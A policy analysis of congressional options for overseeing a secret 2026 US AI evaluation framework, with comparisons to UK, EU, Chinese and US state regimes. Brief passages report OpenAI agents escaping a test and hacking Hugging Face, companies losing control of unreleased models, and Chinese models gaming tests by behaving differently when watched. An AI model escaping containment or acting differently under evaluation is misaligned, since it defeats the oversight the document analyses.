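| Great American AI Act, frontier part, as introduced in the FRONTIER Act | Private assessors licensed by Commerce | Public thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending; each assessor proposes its own benchmarks | Main rules within 180 days; emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | A hearing, then a federal court | Draft released in June; H.R. 9925 introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
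| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI | Voluntary standards and benchmarks | None for clearing a release, since the standards are voluntary | None | S. 3952, introduced in February |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nobody; developers report to Commerce | Commerce sets thresholds by regulation | Regulations within 180 days; company reports within 7 | A hearing before a fine | H.R. 9477, in a House committee since June |
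| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Department | A public computing threshold; classified tests | Programme within 90 days; no limit on the length of a test | None | S. 2938, sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| Cantwell's framework | She favours federal agencies and national laboratories | No bill text | No bill text | No bill text | Announced in October |
| AI provisions in the defence bill | The Defense Department would collect reports on incidents | No criteria for releasing models | None for releasing models | None | Under negotiation |

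Bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027 expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors must introduce them again. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no amendments to Moran's bill and no action after its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The Obernolte-Trahan, Moran, and Hawley-Blumenthal bills would all regulate developers, but none would require the White House to publish the 2026 framework. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make the secrecy more permanent by putting classified testing into law. It would require developers to take part in the tests and hand over materials, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. But it sets no passing score for models and no deadline for the Energy Department to finish testing, so a developer could wait indefinitely without having failed a test.

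Moran's bill would give Congress more information than it gets now. Commerce would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders of a report about an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and 30 days for other reports. It would tell both parties' leaders in each chamber, but only the chairs of the listed committees, so a committee's senior minority member would have to learn of an incident from someone else. The bill would also exempt the reports from FOIA.

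The FRONTIER Act states its pass standard publicly, but in very general terms. An assessor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The assessor chooses the benchmarks with the under secretary's approval. The bill does not require anyone to publish the plan that lists them, but the developer would publish each assessment with sensitive parts removed.

The bill also requires officials to issue regulations under it through the ordinary comment process in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. That section contains the exception for military and foreign affairs functions, so officials might still try to skip the comment period for a rule about cyber weapons. Congress could prevent this by stating in the bill that the exception does not apply.

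### How the FRONTIER Act would have applied to Fable 5

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.

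The secretary could act at once with a provisional order. It would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", set out the criteria for lifting the order, and describe the repair if one was possible. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new written finding.

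If this had been the law when Commerce wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, four congressional committees would have received the order and its basis by 15 June. Anthropic maintained that less capable models could find the same flaws, so it could have argued that its model gave no help beyond what was already publicly available. The order would have expired by 27 July. When Commerce lifted it on 30 June, Commerce would have had to publish a written explanation and justify any redactions.

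The bill would have been less helpful in the first days. The secretary does not have to publish a provisional order, so the public would have waited 18 days for an official explanation. A judge could not have reviewed the order until it became final, except on a constitutional claim, so Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued the government on 23 June, could not have gone ahead with its claim that Commerce had exceeded the export statute.

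Section 8 would also be the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an action that ignored it. But officials could avoid the section by citing a lesser danger and using export controls as before. The bill would then give a company more protection against an order about a catastrophe than against one about a minor jailbreak. A better clause would cover every order that restricts a model because of its capabilities.

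Another provision gives officials a reason not to publish their methods. The bill requires officials to apply the secretary's methods for judging such a risk and attach a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the secretary has published those methods. Congress could remove this incentive by requiring publication.

### Conditions on money

The executive may spend only what Congress has appropriated. A rider, a condition in a spending bill, can forbid a particular use of the money, typically with the words "none of the funds made available by this Act may be used to". Congress can also withhold part of an agency's budget until the agency does something, such as deliver a report. An official who spends money in a way a rider forbids breaks the Antideficiency Act and can be disciplined or, if the violation was deliberate, prosecuted.

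In December 2025, during a dispute over secret records, Congress used the annual defense law to withhold a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave committees the orders behind a series of military strikes on boats, along with unedited video. A similar condition, known as a fence, could withhold part of the budget of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) until it published the unclassified parts of the 2026 framework and gave the rest to named committees. Since ONCD claims that it cannot release any of the text, the fence should also require an unclassified summary.

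Congress funds ONCD and the Treasury through one annual spending bill, NIST and BIS through another, CISA through a third, and the NSA mostly through defence spending. If Congress banned reviews in only one of these bills, agencies funded by the others could continue theirs. A government-wide ban would stop the reviews, but the government would lose its early warning of dangerous models, and Commerce could still send export letters.

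Riders are harder to veto than most bills because a president who vetoes a spending bill may shut down part of the government. But they usually last only a year, and the executive sometimes refuses to obey them. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The office spent about $3,500 on a meeting anyway, and the Justice Department argued that the ban interfered with the president's power over diplomacy. GAO concluded that the office had broken the law. Nobody was prosecuted, but Congress cut the office's budget by about a third the next year.

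The White House might make the same argument about a fence on the AI framework. Its case would be weaker, because publishing a domestic review procedure has little to do with diplomacy. It could still say that Congress was forcing it to disclose classified information, so a requirement to publish a summary would be easier to defend than a requirement to publish the full text.

### Disapproval under the Congressional Review Act

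The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel a rule. Before a new rule takes effect, the agency must send it to both chambers and to GAO. Members then have about 60 working days to propose a joint resolution of disapproval. In the Senate, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee, debate is limited to ten hours, and opponents cannot filibuster. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no effect, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless a new law allows it.

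The Act defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Guidance can qualify even if the agency never called it a rule. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a bulletin on discrimination in car loans and did not send it to Congress. GAO decided in 2017, at a senator's request, that the bulletin was a rule. The Senate treated that opinion as the start of the 60 days, and Congress cancelled the bulletin in 2018.

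The Act does not cover rules of "particular applicability", which concern named parties, so Congress could not have used it against the June letter to Anthropic. An informal request to OpenAI is even less like a rule. The Act also does not cover Executive Order 14409, because the president is not an agency.

The 2026 framework might qualify. The order told several agencies to write the framework, which describes how they will treat future models from any developer who takes part. The administration could argue that, because the framework is voluntary, it falls under another exception, for procedures that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency. A member who disagreed could ask GAO for an opinion, but GAO would first have to get a copy of the text, which the agencies have not published.

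Disapproval would be a poor answer to the complaint about secrecy even if GAO agreed, because it would cancel the framework without making it public. The agencies could not then issue a similar framework, perhaps not even a better one with public deadlines, and officials might return to the case-by-case requests they used in June.

### Counting votes against a veto

A disapproval resolution needs only a simple majority in each chamber, but the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes. The table shows how many Republicans the Democrats would need in 2027, using the 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats that Lau and colleagues report.

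| Step | House votes | Senate votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a disapproval resolution | 218 | 51 | None |
| End debate on an ordinary bill | No such vote | 60 | 4 senators |
| Override a veto | 290 | 67 | 31 representatives and 11 senators |

Absences lower these totals. The reported House result accounts for 432 seats, and if only those members voted, 288 votes would be enough. Even so, about a sixth of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators would have to vote against a president of their own party.

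By the start of 2025, Congress had never overridden a veto of a disapproval resolution. It did override President Trump's veto of the annual defence bill on 1 January 2021, after votes of 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. Members of both parties wanted the military pay and programmes in that bill. An AI provision would have a better chance of becoming law as part of a defence bill than on its own, although negotiators often drop disputed provisions to pass the rest.

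### Why one chamber cannot cancel a decision

From the 1930s, Congress often used an easier method, giving an agency power on the condition that one chamber could cancel the agency's decision by a simple vote. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such decisions, a power known as a legislative veto, and in December 1975 the House voted to reverse his. The Supreme Court ruled the vote invalid. By changing Chadha's legal rights, the House had in effect made law, and the Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and present it to the president. In his dissent, Justice White counted nearly 200 statutes with some form of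 legislative veto.

A clause allowing the Senate alone to lift an order against an AI model would therefore be unconstitutional. Congress can still require officials to notify it and wait before they act. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill on chip exports, would require Commerce to notify committees at least 30 days before approving certain sales to China, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

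Congress already reviews arms sales in much this way, but the president can veto a resolution blocking a sale. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions to block weapons sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. The notices still made the sales public and forced a debate, which would be valuable for AI reviews too. But a waiting period suits a planned change to the criteria better than an emergency.

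Congress can also require its approval before an executive decision takes effect. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does this for its definition of an advanced system, which uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would not apply until Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This would keep the executive from widening the programme on its own, but it would also leave an outdated threshold in place whenever Congress was too slow or divided to approve a new one.

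### Expiry dates and GOLD EAGLE

A power with an expiry date lapses if Congress does nothing, so the executive must ask Congress to renew it. Members can demand something in return.

Executive Order 14409 created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse depends on companies being willing to share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, including security vulnerabilities, in the ways the Act allows. It also lets competitors exchange such information without breaking antitrust law.

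The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, when government funding also ran out. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Homeland Security Committee, had blocked a simple extension because he wanted new limits on the government's involvement in online speech. Congress revived the Act in November as part of a temporary spending law and later extended it to 30 September 2026. When Trump set up GOLD EAGLE, the law that encouraged companies to use it had less than four months left.

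That gave Congress leverage during the dispute over the framework. It could have made renewal of the Act conditional on the administration publishing GOLD EAGLE's terms for companies and the unclassified parts of the framework. But members would have had to insist on this before the deadline, and renewal would probably have been part of a larger spending bill that few of them wanted to delay.

On 30 October, a month after the deadline, ONCD still withheld the entire text of the framework and cited the 2015 Act as one of its reasons. This citation does not by itself show that Congress had renewed the Act, because even if it expires, it continues to protect information that companies shared beforehand.

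A lapse would not close GOLD EAGLE, which Trump created by order. But companies' lawyers might advise them to share less, and hospitals or water companies could wait longer for a warning about a flaw. Threatening a lapse is therefore more useful to Congress than allowing one, but the administration knows members would hesitate to follow through.

A better design would put an expiry date on the review power. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme would end after seven years, which is a long time in AI. De Mooy suggests a trigger that would return the power to Congress for reconsideration if officials repeatedly failed to report on their reviews. This would penalise secrecy without disrupting a well-run programme. Someone other than the reviewing agency, such as the Government Accountability Office, would have to decide whether the trigger had been met.

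### The arguments about legislating now

Some opponents of a law think Congress would fix the rules too early. The FRONTIER Act is a good example of this problem, because it sets its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations and lets the under secretary raise that number but never lower it. If better methods let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power than that, the model would stay outside the law until Congress acted again. This is a strong objection to technical limits in a statute, but it has little force against a duty to give reasons or answer within 30 days, which would make sense whatever the models could do.

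Others fear that a new regulator would slow American companies. The Associated Press reports that Trump resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. Compliance costs could also favour large companies, although the FRONTIER Act applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A future president might also misuse the regulator. The bill does little to prevent this, because the commerce secretary could suspend a model even if the under secretary, who would run the technical work, disagreed.

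However, the administration has already stopped a model without any such law. Rejecting a regulator would leave that power in place, with fewer conditions on its use.

Safety groups want Congress to go further. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government and independent audits, and asked it not to weaken strong state laws. The groups argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

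Binding standards would constrain developers, but they would constrain officials only if the law also specified how officials must apply them. For example, a government could run a compulsory test using criteria that no developer had seen. The September letter calls for transparent evaluations, so its signatories would presumably object to undisclosed criteria, but it does not specify what the government itself should disclose.

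The administration's best argument is that it needs to act quickly. A White House official told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council article. If a model is helping attackers, even a week of hearings could be too long. That justifies letting officials act first, as the FRONTIER Act does, but they should still have to explain their decision afterwards. Officials who had good evidence for a shutdown should be able to write it down within three days.

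Senate leaders looked for a middle position in September. Reuters reported that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. They also considered involving federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. A judge would be a stronger check than a report to Congress, but would need a clear legal standard and access to classified evidence.

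Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. Two weeks later, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, Crowell & Moring still expected openings for bipartisan laws but considered their scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

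### Which tool fits which complaint

| Complaint | Best tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The framework is secret | A fence on ONCD's budget, followed by a statute that requires publication | Officials may classify most of the text |
| Officials can shut down a model without a stated standard | A statute that amends export law and requires written findings | Needs the president's signature or an override |
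| A published rule is harmful | Disapproval under the Congressional Review Act | Also blocks a similar replacement |
| Officials treated one company unfairly | A right of appeal to an independent official or court | May come too late for a product launch |
| Informal requests leave no record | A statute that makes officials record and report them | Hard to enforce if the company stays silent |
| The evaluators lack staff or independence | More money and a statute that fixes the centre's duties | The president still controls who runs it |
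| Temporary powers become permanent | An expiry date | A lapse may hurt people outside the dispute |

A funding fence is the most realistic way for the new majority in 2027 to get the framework. Congress can put the fence in a spending bill that the president would be reluctant to veto, and the executive would only have to hand over a document that already exists. Limits on export controls will be harder to pass because the president would be giving up a power he has already used. Democrats would probably have to offer something in return, such as the limits on state AI laws that Trahan accepted in the June bargain.

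## How do other countries and US states publish and oversee AI evaluation?

China publishes the pass marks for its main AI test, but its legislature has almost no say over them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many test results and has no statute of its own. The European Union (EU), California and New York have set thresholds in law but leave much of the testing to companies. The table shows what the public can see of each part of a framework.

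| Part | United Kingdom | European Union | China | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | None; AISI tests models by agreement | Public: 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | Public: services that could influence public opinion | Public: 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties on firms above $500 million in revenue |
| Description of what is measured | Public for many tests | Public list of four kinds of risk | Public list of 31 risks | Each firm describes its own tests |
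| Test items | Some public, sensitive ones withheld | No duty to publish | Firms write their own; officials' questions are secret | No duty to publish |
| Pass or concern criteria | None published | Each firm sets its own and sends them to the regulator | Public pass marks | Each large firm publishes its own |
| Procedure and deadlines | Mostly in private agreements | Public | Public steps, uncertain length | Public reporting deadlines; no government review |
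| Who takes part and who gets early access | Some developers named | The law requires a public list of covered models | Public list of services that have completed the process | No early-access scheme |
| Results | Published for selected models | Summaries from firms, in some cases | Little beyond the list of services | Summaries from large firms |
| Legal authority | No statute | Public regulation | Public rules and a recommended standard | Public statutes |

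### United Kingdom

In spring 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It also published its first headline results, on cyberattack, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous action. Those results identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers could not tell which company's model had done badly.

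Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that a committee of MPs asked AISI to disclose which models it had tested before release, a summary of the results, and whether it had asked for safety changes. AISI has since published results for named models, including Mythos Preview and Kimi K3. It still doesn't regularly report the changes it requests, although these would best show whether testing affects what companies release.

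The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, covers more than 30 models. techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the results as aggregated. They suggest that safeguards were improving, as Computer Weekly reported, but readers cannot use them to check a developer's claim about a particular model.

AISI publishes no pass mark because it does not decide whether systems are released. It told MPs that it would not call any system "safe" or take responsibility for a release. No law requires it to publish. White House officials stopped CAISI's publications for several weeks in June 2026, and a British minister could probably stop AISI's without asking Parliament.

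In January 2025 the UK government agreed to put AISI on a statutory footing and to consult soon on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By April 2026 its emphasis had changed. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

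AISI has no legal right to test models, so it depends on companies and the US government for access. In October, LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that the institute was testing the latest American models again. The White House had banned British access to them until Narayan lobbied for a reversal. A British statute could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, though it could not force the White House to lift such a ban.

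Parliament's main tool is the select committee, a cross-party group that takes evidence and publishes reports. The government is expected to reply within about two months but does not have to agree. Committees used this tool heavily in autumn 2026:

- On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), gave him two weeks and promised to make his reply public.
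- On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee complained that regulators could neither test systems before release nor stop a release that posed unacceptable risks.
- On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to halt their deployment.

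The November report goes furthest on evaluation. In it, the committee notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when officials and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend a service. Ministers would set the acceptable level of risk using AISI's evidence, and the public would be entitled to know who set the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them.

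Seven of that committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party. In Congress, the president's party also held a majority in 2026, but it mostly left the American framework unchanged. British committee members are more willing to embarrass their own party, but their committees can't force the government to legislate.

The replies so far have committed ministers to little. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the formal response to the human rights committee contained no commitment to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory AISI. The reply to the November report is due around mid-January 2027.

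Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest in a series of private members' bills on AI. Such bills seldom pass without the government's help. The version on the campaign group ControlAI's website, *UK ASI Security Bill*, defines dangerous abilities in words, such as the ability to "independently gain unauthorised access" to networks. The OpenAI models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range already meet that definition, but officials would need tests and cutoffs to apply the bill's other definitions.

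In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer proposed that a committee of both Houses examine any AI bill in draft (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK government has not offered an AI bill, but it does have a bill on the cyber defences of essential services. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs in October that ministers were considering how the bill could protect against new threats. MPs could try to add a duty to test models, but the bill is mainly about the organisations that attackers target.

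A willing government can disclose advice quickly. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, and asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the risks by that same afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. Parliament did not have to force either disclosure. If Burnham or a successor chose not to publish, the House of Commons could demand the papers through a motion called a humble address, which it treats as binding. In December 2018 it held ministers in contempt for not complying with one, and they then published the Attorney General's legal advice on Brexit. But a government with a solid majority can usually vote such a motion down.

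### European Union

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a public threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would far exceed that threshold but fall just below California's.

The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using published criteria that include the model's benchmark results and number of users. The Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of the models in this class.

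These developers have had to test their models and reduce serious risks since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to determine whether a company complies when the company's documents do not settle the question. The office can demand access to the model through an online connection or to its source code, but must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons.

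The Commission can then require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Anthropic had much less on which to base a response when the US Commerce Department wrote to it in June 2026.

The Act does not set a score at which the AI Office must act. Independent experts wrote a more detailed voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each company that signs defines its own risk levels, explains which it considers acceptable, and reports to the AI Office before releasing a model.

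The public sees less than the AI Office does. Companies only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. This resembles tiered disclosure, except that the confidential tier goes to the regulator itself rather than to an outside overseer. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

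The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without passing a new one. It must send the act to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the change by objecting within three months, and each can extend that period by another three. In the Parliament, an objection needs a majority of all members, or 361 of 720.

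The EU's treaties expressly allow either the European Parliament or the Council to veto the Commission's changes alone, whereas the US Supreme Court ruled a one-chamber veto unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes, which otherwise renews automatically every five years. Congress has no comparable power over the classified American threshold.

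Parliament can veto a new threshold but cannot rewrite it, and it has no vote on the code, individual evaluations or fines. It can question the Commission about these, much as a British committee questions a minister.

Amending the AI Act itself requires agreement from the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, mainly to delay the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring software and to give the AI Office a larger role in supervising some applications. The proposal kept the 10²⁵ threshold for training compute and the office's power to evaluate models.

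### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, explains how to carry out the assessment. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but a company that needs the regulator's acceptance has little reason to depart from it.

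The standard requires three banks of test questions:

| What the questions test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions on 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Whether it answers when it should | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

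The third bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Because the sample sizes are public, outsiders can also estimate how reliable the first test is. For example, a model that gives acceptable answers 88 per cent of the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 90 per cent on 1,000 randomly chosen questions.

China's criteria are more detailed than anything the American, British or European authorities have published. They cover 31 risks, including undermining state power, discrimination and violating other people's rights, but a model could pass without anyone learning whether it can attack a computer network. China's example shows that a government can publish numerical pass marks, but not that it would be safe to publish the cutoff for a secret cyber test.

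Companies write their own question banks, so they could train their models on the questions. There is little public evidence of how often they do. A convincing study would compare a model's score on its company's bank with its score on new questions of the same kind, as Zhang and colleagues did for school mathematics.

The evidence of gaming in press reports is weaker. In 2024, when companies were following an earlier document with similar pass marks, the Financial Times reported that officials also asked models their own questions. One developer told the newspaper that models had to respond during testing, but nobody was watching once they went live. Some companies then blocked every question about President Xi Jinping to avoid trouble. This resembles Volkswagen's cars, which behaved differently on the road than in emissions tests, but it is not evidence that anyone trained a model on the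 test questions.

Publication did not make the process fully predictable either. An employee of another company told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first review, had not been given a clear reason, and had asked its competitors what to change.

The committee that wrote the standard published a draft in 2024 so companies and citizens could criticise it, but they had no representative who could block it. The regulator and six other government bodies issued the underlying rules in 2023 without a vote in the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The Congress could override the rules by law, but its members do not oppose the Communist Party's leadership, and the regulator is also the office of a Party commission. A company can sue over an official decision in some cases, but a Chinese court cannot strike down the rules behind it.

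### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to publish their own evaluation frameworks. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what result would lead it to act, and how it uses outside testers. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

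A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and results when it releases a new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. By contrast, ONCD withheld the entire 2026 framework.

California publishes less than it requires companies to publish. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's records law. From 2027, the office must give the legislature an annual report on incidents that does not identify the companies. Another state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, which gives legislators a reason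 to reconsider the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations with the governor, legislators brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them and publish annual reports.

Neither state runs its own tests or approves releases, so neither has government pass marks to disclose. Their laws are evidence that large developers can publish their criteria for concern without revealing test items. The laws do not guarantee strict criteria, because each company chooses its own.

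The Trump administration opposes much state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Commerce's list was to include laws that compel disclosure in ways that violate the First Amendment, an argument that could be made against SB 53. The firm noted that the order does not itself override any state law, and expected the administration to have difficulty winning at least some of the disputes. The administration could therefore be withholding its own framework while arguing in court that a state demands too much disclosure from companies.

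State legislators also have to work around that framework without reading it. California state senator Josh Becker described this problem under oath in the *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). He had voted for SB 813, which would create a state commission and a voluntary system for verifying AI models. The outside organisations that verify the models would have to submit their standards and methods to the state.

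Becker said federal secrecy hampered this work in three ways. Legislators could not fit the bill to the federal standards, which might also cover cybersecurity and model autonomy. They also might face claims that federal law overrides state law, although the US Senate had voted 99–1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation. And he could not tell constituents whether, or on what criteria, a shutdown like the one in June might happen again.

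He contrasted this with SB 813. Consumer groups opposed an early version that linked certification to legal liability, then withdrew their opposition after legislators removed that provision in public. Nobody outside the invited companies had a similar chance to object to the federal draft.

The claim about timing is weaker. Becker signed the declaration on 30 August and asked for disclosure before the session's final votes. But California's constitution bars most bills from passing after 31 August in an even-numbered year, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, so even an immediate court order would have come too late for an ordinary vote. Becker and the group also argued that the state would need the records later, when it put new standards into practice, and the missed deadline does not weaken that argument.

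Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. If the 2026 framework contained such a standard, California would need to read it to make that comparison. Keeping the framework secret might therefore leave companies with both state and federal duties, which the administration says it wants to avoid.

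### Publication and control are separate

The same five governments look quite different when the question is what their legislatures can do.

| Government | Main legislative check | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Committee inquiries that ministers are expected to answer, and binding demands for papers if the Commons votes for them | AISI's access to models and its choice of tests |
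| European Union | Parliament or the Council can block a new threshold | The code of practice and individual evaluations |
| China | In principle, a new national law | In practice, the standard and the regulator's decisions |
| California and New York | Legislators wrote the publication duties and can amend them | Federal reviews and export controls |
| United States, federal | A statute, funding conditions, and subpoenas for a committee majority | Informal requests that leave no record |

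China publishes the most exact criteria but has the weakest legislative check. The US Congress has much stronger formal powers than the British Parliament's committees, but British voters can read far more about their government's tests than Americans can. EU legislators can veto a new threshold, but reports on how companies apply their own criteria mostly stay with the regulator.

No government in the comparison combines secret criteria with close legislative control. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in Congress would come close, because legislators would control the programme's scope and the tests would be classified.

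The Chinese standard shows that publishing evaluation criteria does not guarantee that a regulator answers to a legislature. California's confidential incident reports show that even a legislature that insists on disclosure may keep some evidence from the public. These examples come from too few governments to establish how disclosure and legislative control are usually related.

Disclosure and legislation can still help each other. The British business committee was able to identify gaps in the law partly because AISI and the companies had disclosed so much about tests and incidents. Publishing the 2026 framework would similarly help Congress write a better bill, but officials could replace the published text the next day unless a statute limited how they could change it. If a statute set up the reviews without a duty to publish, Becker and his colleagues would still be unable to read the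 federal standard, as they were in August.
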